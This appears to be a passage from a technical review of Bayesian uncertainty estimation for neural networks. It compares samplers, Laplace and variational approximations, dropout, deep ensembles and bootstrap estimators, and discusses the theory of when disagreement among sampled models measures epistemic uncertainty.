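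Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, examined a sampler that moves through parameter space at constant speed, with the gradient changing only its direction. The sampler adds no noise of its own because minibatches already supply enough. They proved that, in the limit of small steps, this works if the minibatch noise is equally strong in all directions, and that unequal noise distorts the result. Real minibatch noise is usually very unequal. On a ten-dimensional test distribution with a known answer, Langevin dynamics had a squared bias between 0.18 and 0.33 under three kinds of unequal noise. The new sampler, with each parameter rescaled by the strength of its noise, had a squared bias between 0.04 and 0.09. A full-data version had a bias of 0.0001, so rescaling removes much of the error but leaves a good deal of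 it.

Sampling the parameters of large networks also required a safeguard that undoes any step with an unusually large energy error. This safeguard replaces the accept-or-reject stage but doesn't give the same guarantee. Without it, accuracy in a run on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

A single chain of this kind still mostly explores one region. Cyclical versions can visit several regions by repeatedly raising the step size to leave a region and lowering it to sample. The number of samples from each region then depends on the step-size schedule as well as the posterior.

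### Bell curves fitted around one solution

A cheaper approach is to fit a simple distribution that a program can sample directly. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network θ*, assumed to be at a peak of the posterior, and measures how sharply U curves upward around it. The samples come from

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal N\big(\theta^*,\; A^{-1}\big)$$

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of U at θ*. Steep directions get a narrow spread and flat directions a wide one. For a network with 11 million parameters, A has more than 10¹⁴ entries, about 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Practical versions keep only blocks of it in compressed form, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The last-layer version adds little to the cost of training and can be applied to a finished network, but as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, it ignores uncertainty about the features that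 earlier layers compute. Prediction takes either several sampled runs or a single run with an approximate formula. All versions cover one region, and they fit poorly if the valley is not shaped like a bowl.

Mean-field variational inference learns the spread during training. It gives every parameter its own independent bell curve, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and adjusts these values to minimize the KL divergence from the fitted distribution q to the posterior. In the usual algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, which Chang sets out step by step, each update draws standard noise εᵢ and forms a network with weights

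$$\theta_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

It then computes ln q(θ) + U(θ) and its gradient with respect to μ and σ. All the randomness is in ε, so the gradient calculation works as in ordinary training. The number of trained values doubles, and each prediction needs several runs of the network, each with fresh noise.

The independence assumption can make the variance of a prediction too small or too large. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The best mean-field fit gives each a variance of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, its true variance is 3.9, but the fitted distribution gives 0.195, a twentieth of that. If it depends on their difference, the true variance is 0.1, and the fitted one is about twice as large. Disagreement can therefore be wrong by different factors on different inputs, so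 rescaling it by a single factor cannot correct it. Chang reports that the method fails to give calibrated uncertainty between separated clusters of training data, where disagreement should be large.

Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) fits a bell curve to weights recorded during training. After the network has reached a good solution, training continues at a fairly high learning rate, and the program records the weights at intervals. It computes their mean, their individual variances and a few main directions in which they vary together, then samples from a bell curve with those properties. This takes one training run plus some extra epochs, and each prediction needs several networks. The training path covers one region, and its width matches that of the posterior only under special conditions. The width depends on the minibatch size and the learning rate, so doubling the learning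 rate would generally widen the samples even with the same data. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several random starts to cover more regions, which multiplies the training computation by the number of starts.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues compared several methods within a single region, using ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Their main score is the average log probability of the correct label under the averaged prediction, so values closer to zero are better. An ordinary network scored −0.44, a Laplace approximation −0.45, stochastic-gradient HMC −0.39 and their own sampler −0.35. A variational method scored −1.62 even though it labeled 87% of the images correctly. Giving every label the same probability would score −2.30, so the variational result may be due more to poor settings than to the method.

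### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which helps keep units from depending too heavily on one another. Normally, all the units are active at prediction time. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on and running the network repeatedly, treating each random pattern of active units as a parameter sample.

Training requires no extra computation if the network already uses dropout, and only one set of weights needs storing. Prediction requires one run per dropout pattern. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals recorded with light sensors, used 50 dropout runs, compared with five members in its ensembles. All the patterns are parts of one trained network, so they usually represent a single region of parameter space and their predictions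 are strongly correlated.

Gal and Ghahramani called these samples Bayesian because, they argued, dropout training is a form of variational inference. Each sample from the fitted distribution is the same learned set of weights multiplied by random zeros and ones. They argued that, with their choice of prior and a suitable penalty on large weights, ordinary dropout training approximately minimizes the KL divergence from this distribution to the posterior.

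Ian Osband objected in the same year that the spread does not have to shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a network must output 1 for every input by taking a weighted sum of ten hidden units whose value is always 1. Dropout switches off each unit half of the time and doubles the rest. The weights that minimize the expected squared error are all 1/11, and the output then varies around 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.29. This spread is the same for ten training examples as for ten million, because the average loss is the same, whereas a posterior would be far narrower after ten million.

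Hron and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2018. A network has finitely many dropout patterns, so dropout can sample only a finite set of parameter settings, and a continuous posterior gives that set zero probability. The KL divergence that training is supposed to minimize is therefore infinite. Gal and Ghahramani had kept the divergence finite by replacing each setting with a very narrow Gaussian, but it grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow. Hron and colleagues proposed a different objective that stays well defined and can justify the same algorithm.

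Defenders can answer Osband's objection by tuning the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall's *Concrete Dropout* (2017) learns the rate during training, so it can fall as the data set grows. If the rate is fixed, it largely determines how much the sampled networks disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the rate controls both how strongly dropout restrains training and the size of the uncertainty estimate, and the best value for one may not suit the other. Calling the sampled networks posterior samples is an overstatement, but dropout does sample from a definite distribution over networks, and the spread of that distribution can be useful if tests support it.

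### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is built by repeating ordinary training from different random starts, and each trained network counts as one parameter sample. Five networks need five times the compute and storage of one, for both training and prediction, though they can run in parallel. Separate starts usually lead to different regions of parameter space, which is the main advantage over dropout or a single fitted Gaussian.

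Ensemble members are still generally not posterior samples. Training with the usual penalty on large weights moves the parameters toward a peak of the posterior, so *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes an ensemble as a set of equally weighted points at these peaks. In a network with many parameters, a posterior sample is almost never at a peak. Samples from a million-dimensional bell curve lie about a thousand standard deviations from the center, because there is far more volume away from the center than near it.

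When an ensemble fits a straight line, the squared error has a single lowest point, so every member ends up there. Their disagreement is zero even with only three data points, when the posterior may be wide. If a network's error has several valleys, the members differ, but a member's chance of ending in a given valley depends on the random start and the training algorithm rather than on how much posterior probability the valley holds. Adding members solves neither problem. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, points out that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the posterior.

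*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) shows that in very wide networks, the random starting weights are the only source of randomness in training that still affects the result. Each trained network amounts to its initial random function plus a correction that fits the data. Far from the data, the correction fades and the initial functions still differ, so the networks disagree there. The size of that disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights, which engineers usually choose to make training stable, not to express a belief about the problem.

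### Randomized priors and anchors

Two modifications use this effect on purpose. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. On the training data, the trainable network learns to cancel the random one. Elsewhere, training does not enforce this cancellation, so the random networks' outputs still differ and the predictions spread out. A scale factor on the random network's output controls how wide the spread can get. The method requires running one extra network per member, but not training it.

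Pearce and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on approximately Bayesian ensembling, instead changed the penalty on large weights. The usual penalty pulls every member's weights toward zero. In an anchored ensemble, each member m is pulled toward its own fixed point θ₀, drawn from the prior. With squared error, noise variance σ² and prior variance τ², member m minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i + \epsilon_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

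The term εᵢ is random noise with variance σ², drawn separately for each ensemble member and added to the training targets. Pearce and colleagues leave it out of their anchored ensembles, while Osband and colleagues include such noise in their analysis. If the model is linear in its parameters and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, using the anchor and the noise together gives exact posterior samples.

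For one unknown number with σ² = τ² = 1, the posterior variance after one observation is 0.5. The variance across members is 0 in an ordinary ensemble, 0.25 with anchors alone, and 0.5 with anchors and noisy answers. After ten observations, the posterior variance is 0.091, but anchors alone give only 0.008. Where there are no data, anchors alone give the correct variance of 1, which is the variance of the prior. An ensemble that uses only anchors can therefore show the right amount of disagreement far from the data but too little close to it.

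Real networks are not linear in their parameters, so neither version is exact for them. Each member still ends at a peak, but of a randomly altered problem. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) designed ensembles whose members influence one another during training, and proved that these ensembles converge to a well-defined optimum over distributions of parameters. Such guarantees have not clearly improved predictions, since ensembles that had them did not beat ordinary ones in the El Niño study.

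Another option is to start a sampling chain from every ensemble member, so that the chains explore several regions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) uses this combination for networks that make predictions from tables of data. In its tests, plain ensembles improved the log score by 1.7–3.1% over their average member on tables of familiar size. A variational method that stayed within one region improved it by 0.2–2.5% over its own central network, and about eight samples gave the full benefit. Every region usually contributes the same number of samples, so its weight still depends on where training happened to lead, unless a further step reweights the regions.

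### Sampling at the price of training

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid sampling. They write that sampling takes about as long as training if the chain starts from a trained network, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. In their timing test, a single chain with 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. The test used a network with three layers of 16 units and a few hundred parameters. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), one of the studies they cite for the similar running times, also used mostly networks of about this size.

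For larger networks they collect results from other papers. The image results are:

| Network and parameters | Baseline | Measure | Baseline result | Sampling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Log score (higher is better) | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log score (higher is better) | −0.99 | −0.77 |
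| Vision transformer, 22 million | Deep ensemble | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | One network with averaged weights | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | One network with averaged weights | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |

The results for the ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, come from Sommer, Diao and colleagues. On ResNet-18, eight chains with 100 stored samples each give 800 networks, against the ensemble's eight. An older cyclical Langevin sampler did as well as the new one, with a log score of −0.258 against −0.260, so the gain doesn't depend on the latest algorithm. On the vision transformer, the result depended heavily on the step size. The best step size gave a log score of −0.77, but one a third larger gave −1.06,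 which was worse than the ensemble.

Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling also beat the Laplace approximation on these measures with ResNet-18. This holds for the log score, but in the comparison within a single region, Laplace had higher accuracy (0.892 against 0.886). That difference is within the variation between runs.

The 73-million-parameter result is from Paulin and colleagues, who trained for 30 epochs and then sampled for 60. They ran the experiment four times but did not compare the sampler with an ensemble. Their baseline averages the weights recorded late in training into one network, while the sampler averages the predictions of many networks. Averaging predictions helps by itself, because the log loss of an averaged prediction is never worse than the average log loss of its members. An ordinary ensemble might therefore have produced some of the drop from 0.56 to 0.31 too.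 On three smaller image tasks, they did compare sampling with ensembles of equal size, and sampling gave clearly better calibration and slightly better accuracy.

The claim about training compute is roughly correct. Sommer, Diao and colleagues recommend using about half of the training budget for sampling, and Paulin and colleagues used twice that budget. For prediction, Sommer and Rügamer estimate that recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as a single network, even with the work spread over ten processors. They call this the main practical obstacle and want research on compressing a large set of samples into a small one.

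They also answer several objections, including one about storage. They argue that disk space is cheap, and the 800 copies of ResNet-18 would take only about 36 gigabytes. For the largest language models, they argue that any organization able to train one can afford to store several copies. That may be true for a handful, but 800 copies of a trillion-parameter model would fill 1.6 petabytes at two bytes per parameter. They concede that most people cannot sample every weight of such models, and suggest sampling only a small part of the network, such as an added adapter, while keeping the rest fixed.

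Another objection is that the standard Gaussian prior on the weights has no real justification. Sommer and Rügamer reply that networks with this prior have performed very well in recent tests, and that it may usefully constrain large networks. Some experiments had found that an artificially sharpened posterior predicts better than the true one, which suggested that the prior was bad. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of this "cold posterior effect" to the choice of likelihood and to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. However, good predictions on ordinary test sets don't establish that the prior produces reliable disagreement, because it has most influence on inputs far from the training data, and those test sets contain few such inputs.

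Proponents of this kind of sampling accept the criticism that nobody can tell whether a chain has run long enough, and they acknowledge that sampling remains an approximation. They defend leaving out the accept-or-reject stage by arguing that poor starting points and too few samples usually cause larger errors than finite steps do.

The image results are mostly likelihood and accuracy scores, and every score in the table depends only on the averaged prediction, which can be the same whether the samples agree or conflict. Sommer, Diao and colleagues caution that a high log score does not imply a faithful approximation of the posterior. Testing whether the new samplers produce more informative disagreement would require comparing the disagreement on each input with the errors made there, or with a nearly exact posterior.

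## Theory: when disagreement measures missing information

The clearest theory of when disagreement should match errors covers the case where some parameter setting describes the true process exactly, the training data are enough to determine what that setting predicts, and the parameter samples come from the posterior. Real networks do not fully meet any of these conditions, but this case shows how a correct measure of missing information would behave.

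### What the theorems guarantee

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, assume that the prior is literally true. A parameter setting is drawn from the prior, and that setting's model generates the training examples and all future examples. One forecaster knows the setting, and another knows only the prior and the training data. Under logarithmic loss, the second forecaster does best by averaging the settings' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss then exceeds the first forecaster's by exactly the mutual information between the setting and the next label, given the data. Because the prior is true, the posterior gives the actual frequency with which each setting is the true one among all cases with the same training data. Disagreement among posterior samples therefore reflects uncertainty about which setting generated the data.

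On average, this mutual information never rises as data accumulate, because a forecaster could always ignore an extra example. Xu and Raginsky also prove that after n examples, the mutual information is at most 1/n of the total information that the n labels carry about the setting. This is because each label adds, on average, no more information than the one before, so the next label cannot add more than the average so far. For smooth models with d parameters, under further technical conditions, the mutual information eventually shrinks at least as fast as d/(2n).

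A coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, has d = 1. The mutual information is 0.193 nats before the first toss, 0.039 after 10 tosses, 0.0048 after 100 and 0.0005 after 1,000. The last two are close to 1/(2n). The first ten tosses together provide 0.85 nats of information about the bias, so the bound for the next toss is 0.085, a little over twice the true value of 0.039.

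A similar bound applies to the error rate in predicting labels. The forecaster who has only the data has an error rate at most √(I/2) higher than the forecaster who knows the setting, where I is the average mutual information. If I is 0.02 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

All these guarantees are averages over the settings that the prior could produce and the data that could follow, so mutual information can still rise in a single run. For example, if someone is 99% sure that a coin is fair and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has two heads, the mutual information is 0.007 nats, but five heads in a row raise it to 0.14. The rise that Wimmer and colleagues saw when they went from 1% to 2% of CIFAR-10 therefore does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also assumes posterior samples, not ensemble members.

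### The large-data formula

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Anchit Jain and Stephen Bates of MIT derive a formula for a single input and a single fixed truth θ₀:

$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_y \frac{\sigma_y^2}{p_0(y)} + \text{terms that shrink faster than } \tfrac{1}{n}$$

Here p₀(y) is the true probability of label y for this input, and σ_y²/n is the variance of the probabilities that the samples assign to that label when the training set is large.

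The derivation starts from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under its conditions, the posterior narrows to a bell curve near θ₀ with covariance F⁻¹/n. The Fisher information matrix F measures how sharply the likelihood of an average example falls as the parameters move away from θ₀. In this small region, each predicted probability is almost linear in the parameters, so it also follows a bell curve. Jain and Bates then expand the entropy around the averaged prediction. The linear term averages to zero, the quadratic term gives half the variance divided by the probability, and the cubic term becomes negligible.

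With two classes, the formula becomes

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}{2p(1-p)}$$

a form that MacKay had already given in 1992. If p is 0.9 and the samples' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.03, the mutual information is 0.0009/0.18, or 0.005 nats. The same standard deviation at p = 0.5 gives only 0.0018.

Estimating a coin's probability of heads with a standard deviation of 0.03 takes about 100 tosses if the probability is near 0.9, and about 278 if it is near 0.5. The mutual information after n tosses is 1/(2n), so it is larger for the coin near 0.9. A given spread therefore reflects less data when the outcome is nearly certain, and more data would help more in that case. This is a reason to accept that mutual information changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount, a behavior that Wimmer and colleagues criticized.

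### Resampling the data instead of the posterior

The formula depends on the posterior only through a variance, and statisticians have long estimated such variances with the bootstrap, which refits a model to randomly altered copies of its data. Jain and Bates turn this into an estimator of mutual information:

1. Give each of the n training examples a random weight, drawing the weights from a flat Dirichlet distribution. The weights are positive and have a fixed sum, and all such combinations are equally likely.
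2. Train a network to maximize the weighted sum of the log probabilities of the correct labels.
3. Repeat both steps B times to get B networks.
4. Compute the mutual information of the B networks' predictions.

The classic bootstrap instead draws n examples with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the data each time. Jain and Bates expect networks to learn better when every example keeps some weight, but they prove for both versions that the ratio of the true mutual information to the estimate approaches 1 as n grows. The refitted parameters scatter around the full-data fit with the same covariance, F⁻¹/n, as the posterior. For example, if 100 tosses gave 90 heads, resampling them gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.03, which agrees with the calculation above. In a simulation with a two-parameter logistic regression, the bootstrap estimate of mutual information was close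 to the estimate from posterior samples.

A trained network also depends on the random seed, which determines its starting weights and the order of its examples. Jain and Bates therefore train several networks on each reweighted data set and split the estimate into two parts. Write p_{b,s} for the prediction of the network with data set b and seed s, and p̄_b for the average over the seeds of that data set. With B seeds for each of the B data sets,

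$$I_b = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(\bar p_b)}_{\text{data part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \Big[ H(\bar p_b) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_s H(p_{b,s}) \Big]}_{\text{seed part}}$$

Suppose two networks trained on one data set from different seeds give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two trained on another data set give 0.8 and 0.4. The total disagreement is about 0.100 nats, of which 0.094 comes from the seeds and 0.006 from the data. The mutual information of a deep ensemble has the same form as the term in square brackets, except that every training example has equal weight.

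### Experiments with data and seeds

Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. They trained an 18-layer image network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For 900 skin-lesion images labeled benign or malignant, they trained a small network on features from an existing image model. They also fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with 14.5 million parameters, to sort news articles into four topics. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines through the origin, fitted across the test inputs. The last column shows how similarly the deep ensemble and the seed part rank those inputs.

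| Task | Training examples | Networks per ensemble | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

By these slopes, the seeds account for about 65–83% of the bootstrap estimate, which uses a hundred networks trained on reweighted data. An ordinary deep ensemble of ten networks gives roughly 54–78% of that estimate.

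The true share of the seeds may be even larger, because an average over ten seeds still varies somewhat from one group of seeds to the next, and the calculation counts this variation as an effect of the data. If disagreements are small and each data set gets fresh seeds, this variation alone gives a ratio of about 1/B for B networks. The ratio is 0.10 with ten networks and 0.25 with four, and the latter is half of the ImageNet figure. However, short training may exaggerate the effect of the seed. The single CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 epochs and reached 83% accuracy, while this design can exceed 90%.

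An experiment with a single network also suggests that refits around one solution miss much of the disagreement. Jain and Bates imitated 100 refits of a small handwritten-digit network using influence functions, which approximate how a trained network's parameters would change if its training examples were weighted differently. The resulting mutual information correlated with the dropout estimate but was about ten times smaller. They suspect this is because the method starts from one trained network and so leaves out the variation between random seeds.

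Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. A bigger ensemble makes the averaged prediction depend less on which seeds were used, but it doesn't make the members agree. More data might also reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from the seeds.

### What this explains about deep ensembles

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an estimator that converges to the Bayesian answer. The experiments support the claim that ensembles capture the larger part, but the proof of convergence does not apply to these networks. It assumes that only one parameter setting fits the true process and that training gets very close to the best fit. Under those assumptions, every seed leads to almost the same network, and the seed part vanishes relative to the data part as n grows. A deep ensemble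 would then miss nearly all of the mutual information, as it does when it fits a straight line and all its members coincide. The large seed parts in the table are evidence that these networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The experiments explain why resampling the data adds fairly little to an ensemble, but they do not show whether either method matches the posterior. Jain and Bates call correct specification and identifiable parameters doubtful assumptions for deep networks, and note that a large-sample result offers less support when data are scarce.

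Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) are more critical in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. They generated data from a known curve, so they could draw entirely new training sets instead of reweighting one. They trained models on 20 data sets, with ten random starts each, and used the spread of the predictions as their reference. A deep ensemble of ten models captured only the variation from random starts and underestimated the full spread. Bootstrap ensembles also underestimated it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this partly to resampling, which can only reuse examples already in the data set. On the steep, wiggly part of the curve, regularization kept all the ensemble members from learning the true shape, so they made similar errors and disagreed little. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that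 could still be reduced.

The formula d/(2n) describes the limit of large data, so it is also of little use when parameters far outnumber training examples. With 11.2 million parameters and 50,000 images, it gives 112 nats, although mutual information with ten classes cannot exceed 2.3 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out that uncertainty is not guaranteed to fall as 1/n in overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than the data can determine. They still found that measured uncertainty changes predictably with the amount of data and the size of the model, on vision and language tasks. Epistemic uncertainty typically remained non-negligible even with large data sets.

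Disagreement tends to shrink as d grows, although the formula might suggest the opposite. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that it collapses in large models, and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* found that mutual information fell as networks became wider, while accuracy stayed similar. This decline is not necessarily a fault, since larger models may also have less left to learn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss due to epistemic uncertainty into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that does not. Both disagreement and the total epistemic loss shrink with scale, but the total shrinks faster, so disagreement makes up a growing share of it.

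### Parameters that differ without disagreeing

The assumption that only one parameter setting fits the truth fails in almost every network, but some of these failures are harmless. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn a weighted input z into max(0, z), the parameters can remain uncertain after the data have determined every prediction.

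Take a network with two hidden units and the function

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\max(0,\, x) + 2\cdot\max(0,\, -2x)$$

One unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has an incoming weight of −2 and an outgoing weight of 2. With unlimited data, the posterior assigns probability one half to this setting and one half to the setting with the two units swapped. Each incoming weight is then equally likely to be 1 or −2, so its variance is 2.25, and each outgoing weight has a variance of 0.25. The four variances add up to 5. But both settings compute the same function, with f(3) = 3 and f(−1) = 4, so the predictive variance and the mutual information are zero. Averaging the parameters would produce a different network, with f(3) = 0 instead of 3.

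A network with more units than it needs has a continuous version of this freedom. Two copies can replace a unit with incoming weights w₁ and outgoing weight w₂, with one copy's weights multiplied by √c and the other's by √(1 − c), for any c between 0 and 1:

$$\sqrt{c}\,w_2\max(0,\sqrt{c}\,w_1 x) + \sqrt{1-c}\,w_2\max(0,\sqrt{1-c}\,w_1 x) = w_2\max(0, w_1 x)$$

The sum of the squared weights does not change either, so neither the data nor the standard Gaussian prior favors any value of c. Rügamer shows that the posterior for the shares approaches a Dirichlet distribution that depends on the number of inputs. With five inputs and two copies, c has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, no matter how many examples the network is trained on.

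Rügamer tested this on data from a known network with five inputs and five hidden units. He used between 64 and 16,384 training examples, fitted networks with 5 to 40 hidden units, and started each sampling chain from a separately trained solution. In the networks of the true size, the predictions converged to the true function as the number of training examples grew. The variance of the weights within a single ordering of the units vanished, but their total variance across chains stayed constant. In the wider networks, the shares c closely followed the predicted distribution. Each chain switched between orderings less than once on average.

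Rügamer proposes to count the parameter spread as epistemic uncertainty too, by adding the total posterior variance of the weights to the predictive variance. His reason is that some methods use the weights directly. In continual learning, for example, where a network learns one task after another, a program may protect the weights that seem important for earlier tasks. Redundant parameters distort these estimates of importance, and he found that correcting for them helped the network adapt. But the total variance is a single number for the whole network, so it cannot show which inputs have less reliable predictions. In the example above, it would add 5 to the uncertainty of a prediction that is exactly right. Rügamer notes that working with functions instead of parameters largely avoids the problem.

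Swapped and split units also show that the identifiability assumption can be weakened so that the data need to determine only the function the network computes, not its parameters. Splitting leaves the likelihood flat in some directions, so the Fisher information has no inverse and the large-data formula does not apply as written. But disagreement still goes to zero if the posterior narrows to a set of parameter settings that all compute the same function.

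That weaker condition can fail too. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) restricts the inner weights of a two-layer network to a finite list of candidates, which makes the exact averaged prediction computable. For each candidate, fitting the last layer is ordinary Bayesian linear regression, and the candidates' predictions are weighted in proportion to how well they explain the data. Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates designed to fit the training data equally well without relying on swaps or rescaling. Many gave clearly different predictions on new inputs, and the predictive variance increased as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grew in proportion. The prior in this experiment covered only the constructed candidates. With 200,000 candidates drawn from a Gaussian, a single one dominated more often as the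 sizes grew. This suggests that the range of predictions narrows, although Fisher and Marzouk warn that larger networks need more candidates to cover the possibilities. Disagreement of this kind correctly indicates that the data have not settled the answer, but it need not fall as data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which no amount of further data from the same source reduces it.

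## Theory: when disagreement and missing information separate

Young's example of uncertainty that more data cannot reduce has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, J. Every label at input 1 equals J, while each label at input 0 is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1. A drug trial that enrolls only adults could raise a similar problem. If children react to the drug in one of two ways, and adults' reactions give no hint which, then testing one child would reveal more about how children react than testing another ten thousand adults, because the child's reaction would settle the question and the adults' reactions would provide no evidence about it.

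In this example, half of the posterior predicts a label of 0 with certainty and the other half predicts a label of 1 with certainty, so the average entropy is zero and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. More labels from input 0 don't change the mutual information, but a single label from input 1 reduces it to zero. Exact posterior samples would give these same values, so the problem is in the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

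### Reducible by which data?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total, and people usually take "reducible" to mean removable with more training data. By that definition, the uncertainty about the hidden coin must be aleatoric, since no number of labels from input 0 removes it. But the average entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, is zero, because anyone who knew J could predict the label perfectly. Young concludes that defining epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information is inconsistent with defining it as the part that vanishes with more training data.

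The contradiction is exact only if the training data never include input 1. If one example in 10,000 comes from input 1, the average mutual information after n examples is 0.693 × 0.9999ⁿ, because a single such example reveals J. This average is still 0.255 after 10,000 examples but practically zero after 100,000. The definition then holds in principle, but it is little help to someone who can get only a few thousand examples.

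Mutual information falls much faster when the data come from the relevant input. In a noisy version of the example, labels at input 1 match J 90% of the time, and the mutual information starts at 0.368 nats. A million labels from input 0 leave it unchanged, while one label from input 1 lowers it to 0.146 and ten lower it to less than 0.007 on average.

One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young answers that this changes the definition, because whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data someone can collect. Young would therefore divide epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from a different source would.

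*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* had already taken a similar position, defining the reducible part as the expected fall in uncertainty for a given loss function, learning method and data-collection policy. The policy can stop mattering in the long run, but only if the model is correct, the Bayesian updating is exact, and the policy collects inputs densely across the input space. A policy that never collects input 1 fails the last condition. Bickford Smith and colleagues also suggest focusing less on the effect of unlimited data and more on estimating how much a realistic batch of new data would help.

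Young replies that people who would never defend the strict definition still build it into their work. Some validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one popular method includes this shrinkage in its formula. The criticism is fair for those practices but applies less to active learning. BALD, the rule that asks for the label with the highest mutual information, gives input 1 a score of 0.693 and input 0 a score of zero. BALD therefore picks the right example if someone can label input 1. Even if nobody can, the zero score is correct, because more labels from input 0 would be worthless. The mistake would be to respond to high disagreement at input 1 by collecting more data from input 0.

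### Data that increase mutual information

Young also derives how any new observation Z changes the mutual information between J and the label Y that someone wants to predict. Averaged over possible data,

$$I(J;Y \mid D) - I(J;Y \mid D,Z) = I(J;Z \mid D) - I(J;Z \mid D,Y)$$

The left side is the amount by which Z reduces the mutual information. On the right, the first term is the information Z gives about J, and the second is the information Z would give about J if Y were already known. If Z by itself reveals nothing about J, the first term is zero, so the mutual information can only stay the same or rise.

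For example, let J and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Knowing J doesn't help predict Y until Z is also known. J then determines Y, so the mutual information between J and Y rises from zero to 0.693 nats.

A less artificial case uses two families of smooth random curves that behave identically between −3 and 3, but one family swings more widely outside that range. All the training examples come from inside the range, so they cannot show which family the curve came from. For a query at 4, the average mutual information between the family and the answer rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32.

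This is consistent with Xu and Raginsky's proof that the average mutual information never rises as data accumulate, because their theorem is about the complete model, which here is the curve itself, while J identifies only the family. More examples make each family's prediction at 4 more precise, so the two predictions overlap less and knowing the family becomes more useful. The information still missing about the whole curve falls on average, so parameter samples that each specify a complete curve would disagree less with more data, even while the part of their disagreement due to the family grew.

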